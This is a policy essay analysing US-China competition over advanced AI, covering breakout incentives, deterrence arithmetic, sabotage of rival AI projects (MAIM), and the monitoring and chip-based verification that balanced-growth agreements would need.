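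Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, expects no clear winner either, for reasons that have little to do with nuclear weapons. The United States and China are competing in several areas, including the most capable models, computing capacity, worldwide adoption, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. In January 2026 American companies were ahead in models and computing, but Chinese models were already nearly as good for everyday work such as translation and routine code. China could gain ground by spreading cheaper technology abroad and putting AI into machines. Kahl calls the likely result an asymmetric form of bipolarity, in which the two powers lead in different areas and have to manage shared risks together.

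Kahl thought this outcome had become more likely after President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The new limits the United States set in November 2026 weaken that part of the case. More generally, Kahl describes today's competition, which could change if AI systems came to do most research and engineering. A country with far more computing capacity might then convert it into leads in robotics and weapons as well. Until then, though, Kahl's picture of two powers with different strengths seems more realistic than a race with one finish line.

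In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney puts the chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage by developing superintelligence alone at more than 50 percent. A reader who had spent some time on the question replied that it was below 10 percent, because hardly any of the proposed capabilities would reliably prevent retaliation or bring a decisive victory. A country sure that it would develop superintelligence alone would be tempted to break out at Delaney's figure if it valued every unit equally, but at the reader's figure it would comply in every case in the table.

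Neither figure is based on a model or data, and governments will act on their own beliefs. Delaney warns that a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage is in the position of a declining power and may attack first. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, a leader's belief that a rival is about to achieve one could start a war. Brundage gives a similar warning, and Kreps considers the long period of uncertainty before AGI more dangerous than AGI itself.

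This fear may never take hold. The reader who put the chance below 10 percent also expects most governments to be too sceptical of a decisive advantage to attack over it. Another of Delaney's readers thinks that superintelligence will look mostly like a harmless commercial product, and that its military uses will spread gradually, as those of computers did. But overestimating the chance of a decisive advantage could be just as harmful as underestimating it. If an ambitious leader's advisers put the chance of a successful breakout at 60 percent when it is really 10 percent, the leader may attempt one.

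## What must be balanced as both sides grow

Two powers that want to deny each other a decisive advantage have to agree on what to measure. Forethought's proposal keeps the ratio of their forces steady by having both grow in proportion. The two powers could instead hold steady the absolute gap between them, each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, or the time either side would need for a breakout. The choice hardly matters while neither side grows, but once both do, these four quantities can move in different directions.

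Suppose the stronger power has 120 missiles and 120 units of computing capacity, and its rival has 100 of each. A surprise attack by the stronger power would destroy 90 percent of the rival's missiles, and the rival needs 50 survivors to do unacceptable damage in return. A breakout requires a research project, such as designing a new weapon, that would occupy 600 units of computing capacity for a year. Both powers then grow tenfold, and nothing else changes.

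| Measure | Before growth | After tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of forces | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Absolute gap | 20 | 200 |
| Rival's missiles that survive an attack | 10 | 100 |
| Time the stronger power needs for a breakout | 5 years | 6 months |

Growth on both sides gives the rival a deterrent it lacked before, but leaves it a tenth as much time to notice a breakout. An inspector who checked only the ratio between the two sides' forces would miss both changes.

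If the two powers held the gap at 20 instead, they would end up with 1,020 and 1,000 units. The stronger power would have given up nearly all of its relative lead, yet it could still finish the breakout project in about seven months. To keep the breakout time at five years as total computing capacity grew, the two governments would have to limit the stronger power to using 120 of its 1,200 units for dangerous research. The other 1,080 could run hospitals and factories. This rule fits the purpose of the deal best, but inspectors would have to check what the computers were doing as well as how many there were.

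Forces that can survive a first strike deter an attack, and a long breakout time gives the other side time to respond if one side starts to race. The ratio and the gap between the two sides matter only because they affect survivability and breakout time, but negotiators like them because ships, missiles and data centres are easy to count. The naval treaties between the world wars, for example, set tonnage ratios.

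### Equal forces that tempt both sides to attack

Two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying it. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which happens 4 percent of the time.

If each missile carries one warhead, attacking is unattractive whether the attacker aims two warheads at each silo or one. With two per silo, the attacker's whole force covers only 500 silos and destroys about 480, leaving the attacker with no missiles and the victim with about 520. With one per silo, the attack destroys 800, but the attacker still has no missiles left and faces 200.

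If each missile carries ten warheads, an attacker needs only 200 missiles to aim two warheads at each of the victim's 1,000 silos. The strike destroys about 960 of them. The attacker still has 800 missiles with 8,000 warheads, while the victim has about 40 missiles with 400 warheads.

The two countries have equal forces in both cases. What changes is the number of enemy missiles that each missile fired can destroy:

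m × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / k

Here m is the number of warheads per missile, k is the number aimed at each silo, and p is the chance that one warhead succeeds. With one warhead per missile, the result is 0.48, so the attacker uses more missiles than it destroys. With three, the result is above 1, so the attacker destroys more than it uses, and with ten it is 4.8.

Either country could be the attacker, so in a crisis each would know that it might lose 96 percent of its silos if it waited. Powell found that a peaceful bargain becomes harder to sustain when striking first greatly improves the odds, as it would here. The temptation to strike first would remain if both arsenals grew in proportion. With 10,000 missiles on each side, the victim would have 400 left instead of 40, but each missile fired would still destroy 4.8 of the other side's.

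The arithmetic leaves out several things that would make an attacker hesitate. Four hundred warheads could destroy most of the attacker's large cities, and the victim might launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived. The victim may also keep part of its force elsewhere, such as on submarines that the attacker can't find. With 200 of its 1,000 missiles on those submarines, about 232 would survive. Moving missiles to sea, or replacing ten-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones, would therefore do more for stability than another round of matched growth.

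### How the advantage of attack changes with scale

A side can gain an advantage from the offence-defence balance as well as from striking first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define this balance as the relative ease of attacking and defending. They measure it by dividing the defender's investment by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is one-third. A higher ratio means that attacking is easier.

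Some earlier definitions implied that an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense would need $6 million to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, so an agreement that relies on proportional growth may not keep the two sides balanced.

They illustrate this with a simple model of an invasion. A defender has to guard a border with ten possible points of attack and does not know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces but can fit only so many at one point. The defender has the advantage of cover, so each defending division takes two attacking divisions out of the fight. If at most ten divisions fit at each point, the model gives these results for two equal armies:

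| Divisions on each side | Attacking divisions that break through |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 30 | 12 |
| 40 | 8 |
| 50 or more | 0 |

Suppose two equal armies face each other and the defender spreads its divisions evenly across ten points. With ten divisions each, the defender has one at every point, so the attacker can send all ten to a single point, lose two and get eight through. With 50 each, the defender has five at every point, which is enough to stop the most the attacker can fit there. Equal growth therefore favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

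Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find some of them at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each side finds 10 flaws, the attacker can expect to have 9 it can use. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25, and if each finds 90, the number falls back to 9. Better AI tools on both sides could therefore make cyberattacks easier at first and harder later. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better at every stage. The defender reaches the safer stage only if it finds flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

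In both examples, defenders eventually cover everything the attacker could use. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this would happen with missiles. They consider a warship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, an average of 20 out of 100 missiles get through. If both sides grow tenfold, 200 out of 1,000 do. The ship could prevent this only by surrounding itself with a wall of interceptors, but they would probably get in one another's way. Drones that can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn might form such a wall, though this is far from certain.

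Proportional growth in missiles and interceptors is bad for the ship but may be good for deterrence, because it would make a retaliating country's missiles more likely to get through. This holds only if defending a country resembles defending a ship and the retaliating country still has a large share of its missiles.

A balance that is safe at one size may not be safe at another. In the invasion model, growing from 10 divisions to 20 makes both countries less secure, while growing from 40 to 50 makes them safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect such effects to matter more as AI spreads, because copying a program costs little and factories may be able to build cheap robots in enormous numbers. A treaty could try to get both sides through the dangerous middle range quickly, or stop them before they reach it. Either approach would require negotiators to know where the range begins and ends, and the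 model's exact figures depend on assumptions that no real border satisfies.

A middle position may be the worst for another reason. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks cheaply. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and relatively cheap. In between, they have to spend heavily on deterrence, and the wars that do occur are large. In this model, then, shifts towards offence are not all equally harmful. But a power could still lose its whole future share in a short, cheap war.

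### Why limiting defences can help

Defences can make it safer to strike first, even though they kill nobody. In the example with ten warheads per missile, suppose each country also builds 500 interceptors, each of which reliably stops one warhead. In a full attack by 1,000 missiles, 9,500 of the 10,000 warheads would still get through. But a country that struck first would face only about 400 warheads in return, and its interceptors could stop them all.

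A missile shield is nearly useless to the victim of a first strike but extremely valuable to the attacker. If both countries build one, each becomes more dangerous to the other, even though they remain equal and neither has added an offensive weapon. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* illustrates this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that Washington and Moscow would stay vulnerable to each other.

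A limit on interceptors has to depend on how many warheads would survive an attack. Five hundred interceptors would stop a retaliation by 400 warheads but not one by 2,320, the number the country with 200 missiles at sea would have left. A country could therefore respond to a rival's shield by making more of its own missiles able to survive an attack, without any limit on the shield. That may be easier to arrange than a treaty, but it costs more and can set off another round of building.

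Governments also have good reasons to want defences, since a few interceptors could stop an accidental launch or an attack by a small nuclear power. A limit could allow for these interceptors, as long as the permitted number stayed far below the number of warheads either great power could send in retaliation. It would be harder to explain to voters why their government had agreed to leave them exposed to the other great power.

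### If AI makes hidden forces easier to find

Retaliatory forces survive mainly because the enemy cannot find or reach them all. RAND (2018) warned that the nuclear balance depends on several conditions that might not last, because computers with access to more data can do tasks that once required human effort. These tasks include searching satellite images for mobile launchers and sifting signals from many sensors for traces of a submarine.

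Suppose a country keeps its retaliatory force on ten submarines, and an attacker has to sink all of them to be safe. The attacker's chance of success depends on how likely it is to find and destroy each one:

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A large early improvement in detection would change little, but a small later one could change a great deal, so the submarines' owner might see no reason for alarm until late. If the owner doubled its fleet from 10 to 20, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of finding each submarine would see its chance of finding them all fall from 35 to 12 percent. Matched growth could therefore add some safety as long as the attacker's search improved slowly.

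These figures treat each submarine's survival as independent of the others'. But a new sensor that revealed one submarine might reveal them all, and then a larger fleet would be no protection. The attacker's plan could also fail all at once, for example if every part of it relied on the same false assumption. That possibility supports Fearon's view that even a superintelligent planner could not be confident in an attack it had never tested.

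Interception makes the problem worse because an attacker does not have to destroy every weapon in its first strike. If it sank nine of ten submarines and the last one carried 200 warheads, a shield of 500 interceptors would be enough to stop them. Better detection and better interception are more dangerous together than either is alone, so a deal that capped interceptors would be worth having even if it could not prevent advances in detection.

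A government that begins to doubt its retaliatory force can add decoys, keep its missiles moving or build different kinds of weapons. These measures make an attack less attractive without threatening the rival's deterrent. The government can also prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack, which needs no new hardware but raises the risk that a false alarm will start a nuclear war. A well-designed deal would permit decoys and this kind of concealment, even though they make inspection harder.

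### Keeping each other's AI projects vulnerable

Missile treaties were meant to keep cities vulnerable. In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed something similar for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would threaten to disable, by sabotage or open attack, any rival project that looked like a bid for sole control of superintelligence. Forethought treats MAIM as one version of its own suggestion that both sides might at first want to keep a way to disable each other's capabilities, even though this would leave their own exposed.

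Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while under MAIM it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. MAIM therefore depends much more on making breakouts fail than on the penalty for failing. The threshold in "What a decisive advantage is and why it ends the game" shows why. If sabotage only returned a state to its previous half share, the state would lose nothing by attempting a breakout, so any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile. If wasted spending and lost trade left the state with 40 percent after a failed attempt, then to deter the attempt, sabotage would have to hold its chance of success below 17 percent, or below 24 percent for a government with logarithmic values.

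The sharpest criticism comes from RAND. In an early commentary, Iskander Rehman and colleagues argued that a state told to halt its AI programme would lose about as much by halting as by being attacked, so the threat of attack might not deter it. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the objection that the threat isn't credible and adds that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also block the attack, and each side would watch the other's research so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

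Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, had already answered the early commentary and other critics. They argue that sabotage is feasible because advanced AI needs enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, laboratories have poor security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. They reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, since a country can disable a project without being attacked first, and the threat of sabotage works even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

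They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that a race to superintelligence would create anyway. If governments are going to consider sabotage, they would do better to discuss which activities would provoke it and to begin with mild measures. They suggest "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own, as a red line. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line, and that even a state determined to race would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions.

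The dispute is partly about what an attack would have to achieve. RAND's objection is strong against a plan to end a great power's AI programme, which would mean destroying hundreds of sites and probably starting a war. It is weaker against a plan to delay one project by a few months, which might take a single well-placed cyberattack. But a delay is useful only if the injured side can impose another one later, or can use the time to catch up or negotiate. Sabotage is therefore more credible as one of several measures in repeated dealings than as a way to stop a breakout permanently.

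Hendrycks and Khoja are less helpful on when to act. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to respond, but another of their critics thinks it could take days or weeks. They also reply that ambiguous threats have often worked. That is true for cyberattacks on power grids, because everyone can see a blackout, but a research programme may give no such visible sign.

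RAND researchers would rather make AI systems harder to disable. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would offer total control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends a more resilient AI sector and better ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win or slow the AI race.

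Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The two recommendations conflict because data centres serve different purposes. Protecting a data centre makes an attack less tempting if it runs power grids or the communications a country would need to retaliate, but makes a breakout easier if it trains a system meant to achieve a decisive advantage. Two governments could agree to disperse and defend the computers behind essential services while leaving the largest research sites exposed. They would then have to stop each other from moving research to the protected sites, which is much faster than building new ones.

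### Whether the two sides must be equal

None of these measures requires the two powers to be equal. If 50 surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, a country that would have 60 left after one can deter a rival with thousands. In a review of the debate over MAIM, Delaney suggests that China might also avoid being disempowered in AI if it stayed close behind the United States.

Some inequality may even help. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a draft model in which a leader and a laggard accumulate knowledge about AI. In each round, each side can pay to do research, which may bring a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery might also be transformative AI, which ends the race and then rewards the winner and harms the loser in every later round.

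The leader and the laggard can avoid a race through a bargain. The laggard stops its own research, and the leader shares one older piece of knowledge each time it discovers something new. This keeps the absolute gap between them constant while both advance. If either breaks the terms, both race from then on.

A leader will want the bargain only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, and a laggard will want it only if it is far enough behind to expect to lose a race. In one example, research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery in each round, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the transformative one. The loser of the race loses four times as much per round as the winner gains.

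| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The laggard prefers to race |
| 2 | Both keep the bargain |
| 3 or more | The leader prefers to race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it does not always occur. If everyday advances in AI bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, so a large gap prevents a race. If everyday advances are very valuable, no gap is large enough to prevent one. The effect appears between these two cases, when discoveries come often, each has only a small chance of being transformative, and the stakes are high.

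In this example, the bargain is possible only because the stakes are high. When Stafford and Trager make losing only as bad as winning is good, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because it no longer fears losing to the laggard enough. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, a larger prize for being first makes cooperation harder, because the two countries start level and the prize tempts both. A leader that already expects to be first has more to lose from reopening the race.

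In the model, whether a deal lasts also depends on what the leader offers. Suppose the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race instead of sharing knowledge. The gap then grows with every discovery, until the laggard is too far behind to threaten the leader and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will return to the race shortly before that point. The leader can predict this too, so it stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal can collapse from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat. For the same reason, a power that accepts a smaller share of resources should want part of it in forms that preserve its ability to respond, such as chips or technical knowledge, and should be wary of a deal that offers only revenue.

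The bargain does not need perfect inspection. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but the leader can sometimes still trust it to comply because an accident would reveal the secret work and the breakthrough is probably far away. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. The gap between them then drifts, and an unlucky leader may have nothing left to share. The laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating, so the bargain may collapse even if the leader is honest.

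Unlike in the bargain Forethought has in mind, the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model concedes the breakthrough. It receives older technology until the race ends, when the leader wins and the laggard suffers the harm of losing. The model therefore supports the claim that unequal powers can restrain themselves before a breakthrough, but not the claim that the weaker one would be safe afterwards. It also leaves out war and sabotage, and nobody knows how many real discoveries a gap of one, two or three in the model would represent.

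### Where the United States and China stand

Whether the real gap is too small or too large depends on the indicator used. American companies have about seven times as much AI computing capacity as Chinese ones, according to the figures in Kahl's article.

The two countries' AI systems are much closer in ability. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that the United States and China were probably only months apart, but they thought a country could leap far ahead if its AI systems took over AI research.

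The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 the United States had about 3,700 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile and China had about 600.

| Indicator | American lead |
|---|---|
| National AI computing capacity | About 7 to 1 |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles | About 6 to 1 |
| Ability of AI systems | Probably some months |

The indicators measure different things. Warhead numbers matter for retaliation, and China's smaller arsenal may suffice if enough of it would survive an attack and get past American defences. Total computing capacity is a better guide to who could finish a breakout project sooner. The lag in capability shows how close the two countries are at one moment, but the advantage from a few months' lead depends on the pace of progress. A side three months behind faces a rival that is 19 percent more capable if capability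 doubles every year, or eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

China would have little reason to accept a deal that fixed today's ratio of computing capacity, because it would hold China at about one-seventh of the American level indefinitely. Keeping the two countries' models within a few months of each other would instead require the United States to slow down or share its technology whenever its larger capacity began to push its models further ahead. Each government would therefore prefer the indicator that favours it, and negotiators could disagree about the starting point even if they agreed that forces should grow in proportion.

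Stafford and Trager's model suggests a further danger. An American government that judges the balance by data centres may conclude that China is too far behind to threaten it, and see no need for a bargain. A Chinese government that judges it by AI models may conclude that it is close enough to overtake the United States, and also prefer to race. Better intelligence might not cure this mutual optimism, because both governments could have accurate figures and still disagree about which ones mattered.

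## Detecting a violation in time to answer it

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on an indicator and held it level, one of them might still cheat. The other could protect itself only if it saw the violation early enough and was willing to respond. It might spot a forbidden data centre by satellite only after the owner had used it to get what it wanted. Or it might learn of a breach in time but decide that responding was not worth a confrontation.

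The response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the moment the other side can no longer answer it. Detection and response must both fit inside this window. If a breakout takes twelve months to become decisive and the injured side needs three months to start its own programme, inspectors have nine months to detect the breakout.

### How the window shrinks during a pause

The economist Li Gan calculates such a window in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan models an agreement to pause frontier AI development, so the results need some adapting before they apply to two powers that keep growing.

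Suppose one country leads in AI and another is six months behind. Both stop making their AI systems more capable, but they continue safety research and keep adding computers, so computing capacity doubles every six months. The follower then secretly resumes development. Its breakout succeeds if it catches up to the leader's paused systems before the leader reacts.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, twice the original lag. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and the rest from its own research. This spread closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mainly through its own slower research.

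The window then shrinks even if both sides comply. More computers make research faster, so a follower that starts cheating later needs less time. It would need 8.61 months after a year of compliance and 5.74 months after two. Comparing the two countries' AI systems would not reveal this change, because the gap between them would look the same throughout. A rule that guaranteed detection within ten months would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later.

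### Why a 32 percent chance of detection can be enough

Gan gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4. The two countries share control equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both values is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country that advances while the other keeps waiting therefore has an 80 percent chance of 5, minus 0.8, for an expected payoff of 3.2, and the waiting country gets 0.6. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race.

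If the leader discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and the two countries race. A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if it escapes detection and loses 1.5 if it doesn't. Because the loss is about twice the gain, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent.

A 32 percent chance of failure makes cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway, because it misjudged the odds or wanted control more than Gan assumes, would succeed 68 percent of the time.

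The required chance also depends on what happens to a cheater after detection. With the other payoffs unchanged, it varies as follows:

| What a detected cheater ends up with | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (a full race) | 32% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 2.3 | 78% |
| 2.5 (the original deal, with no penalty) | 100% |

Forethought's small, measured responses would therefore deter a breakout only if detection were nearly certain. Minor breaches are easier to deter. If an undetected one were worth 2.6 and a detected one 2.3, a 33 percent chance of detection would be enough. Deterrence becomes much harder as the value of a successful breakout rises. If that value were 10 instead of 3.2, the required chance of detection would rise from 32 percent to 83 percent.

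### What each side will pay for monitoring

Gan treats discoveries as random events that occur at an average rate of m a month while one side is cheating. The chance of at least one discovery within a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). For a 32 percent chance within 12 months, m must be about 0.032, which means inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation. A shorter window would require faster detection to give the same chance.

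Monitoring that yields an average of m discoveries per month costs each country 27m. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than that for monitoring. This caps m at about 0.056, or one discovery every 18 months on average. At that rate, the chance of detection takes 6.89 months to reach 32 percent. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the deal is worth.

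| Months into the pause | Response window | Slowest average detection that still deters | Value of the deal after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1, so both countries have reason to keep the deal until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, they would have reason to keep it at least until month 31.8. A breakout begun after that could not succeed before the pause ended on schedule at month 36. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would never start the deal.

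A slow response also shortens the deal, by about four months for each month of delay. If the leader needed one month to restart its programme, the deal would last until month 14.8, and if it needed two, until month 10.9. A government might therefore gain as much from preparing its response as from paying for more inspections.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, so month 18.9 is not a forecast for any real treaty. The more reliable result is that the window shrinks towards zero as long as computing capacity keeps growing during the pause and nothing else changes. A five-year pause like the one in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* would need much better terms than those in Gan's example. One improvement would be to commit both countries to the same safety research. In the example, this makes restraint safer and therefore more valuable, which extends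 the deal to month 25.5.

There are two reasons to doubt the example. Even if both governments spent everything they gained from the deal on monitoring, they would catch a breakout that began on the first day only 49 percent of the time. Many governments would find that hard to accept, whatever the model implies about incentives. The example also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, but if the follower cheated undetected for all 36 months, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI in the model first, less than four months after it restarted. The breakout therefore matters only if the follower could do something important with a temporary lead.

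### Why near-equals have less time

A lead gives its holder time to respond to cheating, because the follower must first catch up. If the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader but was still six months behind, it would rely on its own research and catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either side would pay for in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, a deal could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

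Between countries that are also equal in capability, a cheater moves ahead at once. A tiny lead would seldom be decisive, so what counts is how large a lead a cheater would need. Gan measures this in months of full-speed progress from the start of the model:

| Lead that would be decisive | How long the deal lasts |
|---|---|
| 6 months | It never starts |
| 9 months | Until month 5.7 |
| 12 months | Until month 12.4 |
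| 18 months | Until month 22.8 |

When a deal tries to keep two powers level, parity reassures each side that it is not already losing, but it also removes the lead that would give the stronger side time to react to a violation. Two equal powers would therefore need faster inspections than two unequal ones, or technology in which a small lead brings little advantage.

This does not show, however, that peace requires a clear American lead. The cushion protects only the leader, because a leader that cheats is already ahead. In the main example, Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If growing computing capacity shortened that window as well, the deal would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The deal would also end sooner if the leader expected more than half of control in a race, because the follower would have less to gain from complying.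 It would last until month 10.8 if the leader expected 55 percent, and until month 2.9 if it expected 60 percent.

### When both sides keep growing

Some of this also applies to balanced growth. The 32 percent depends only on the payoffs, so it would be the same for any deal with those payoffs. The two powers would still need a window long enough for affordable monitoring to reach the required chance of detection. But the figures in months do not carry over, because most of them measure how long a cheater needs to overtake a rival that is standing still.

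A rival that keeps advancing is harder to overtake than one that has stopped. In Gan's main example, a leader that put just under 1 percent of its computing capacity into research would stay ahead of the follower indefinitely, even if the follower went at full speed. But the follower would close most of the gap, leaving the leader with little time to spare.

Suppose two powers start equal, a twofold lead would be decisive, and a cheater at full speed doubles its capability every 12 months. If its rival had paused, the cheater would gain a decisive lead in 12 months. If the rival kept to an agreed pace of doubling every 24 months, the cheater would need 24 months, and if the agreed pace were a doubling every 18 months, it would need 36. An agreed pace close to full speed therefore limits how quickly a cheater can pull ahead, but it also means the deal restrains very little.

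Growth also makes violations harder to recognise, because inspectors have to distinguish, for example, 26 percent annual growth from an agreed 20 percent. A cheater growing at 26 percent would have 5 percent more capacity than allowed after one year, 10 percent more after two and 16 percent more after three. Inspectors who could measure capacity only to within 10 percent would need about two years to be sure of a violation.

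A decisive project may require a fixed amount of computing rather than a lead over the rival. If so, growth shortens the window for detecting and answering a violation, even if the ratio between the two sides stays the same (see "What must be balanced as both sides grow"). Negotiators would therefore have to estimate the window under both assumptions and plan for the shorter one.

### Inspections that expose too much

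Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses, but a government may care more about what the inspectors learn. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this concern is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but they can also reveal where its weapons are, how its defences work or how weak it is. That knowledge may tempt the other state to attack or build up its own forces.

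In one model of arms control, a deal that relies on inspections needs enough openness to deter cheating. But above a certain level of openness, the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the minimum needed to deter cheating is higher than this limit, no amount of inspection will work, even if both states would be better off with fewer weapons.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. They wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam himself, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

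Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could report on huge ships that took years to build. But a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so France insisted on inspections for any limits on air or land forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would discover how far its military stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

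A very large AI data centre is hard to hide, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it is serving customers, designing medicines or training a system for war. An inspector who could find out might also learn which computers the armed forces depend on and how to disable them.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect arms control for AI in general to fail because military and civilian uses look nearly the same and AI will spread through both. They are more hopeful about limits on superintelligence alone. A superintelligence project would stand out from most commercial work, and a country's economy would not yet depend on it. To protect secrets, a government could keep its largest training clusters separate from the computers that run its military AI. This is a reasonable argument for banning one kind of project, but it is weaker support for balanced growth, which would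 require inspectors to monitor broad capabilities that both economies already use.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because neither state would want to build superintelligence if it trusted the other not to. Gan reaches a similar conclusion from an example in which each side would like to cheat but a modest chance of detection deters it. If a government thought it could break out safely, Gan's example would be the better guide.

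Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible when inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, even if one state can arm quickly and the other can respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slow state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. Gan finds that a short window can rule out a deal, but in a model where detection is slow and expensive.

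The result also assumes that a state can respond as quickly after complying with a deal as it could have without one. That might not be true after a long pause, when researchers may have moved to other work. Balanced growth has an advantage here because both sides keep active programmes they can speed up.

A limit on openness could shorten a deal considerably. If security concerns in Gan's example restricted inspections so much that they took 25 months on average to find a violation, the window would have to be about 9.6 months instead of 6.89. The deal would then last a little over eight months.

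### Checks built into AI chips

Inspectors could expose fewer military secrets by using a device that reveals only the fact they need to check. In the 1980s American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose giving each AI chip a second processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could certify what the chip had done, such as whether it had taken part in a training run above an agreed size, while the owner kept other details private. It could also block forbidden work.

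Both countries would have to trust the device. They could design it together, or each could supply its own processor and have the chip lock itself if the two processors' results differed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. Testing one in every thousand would give them a 63 percent chance of catching a compromised batch of 1,000, but only about a 10 percent chance of catching a batch of 100. Such checks are therefore fairly good at preventing a country from secretly training a large system, which takes many chips, but much worse at preventing the theft of a finished AI model, for which a single compromised device might be enough.

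*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of how a cluster uses its computers without requiring a processor that both sides trust. Neither this method nor a perfect chip in every declared data centre would address computers that a country never declared.

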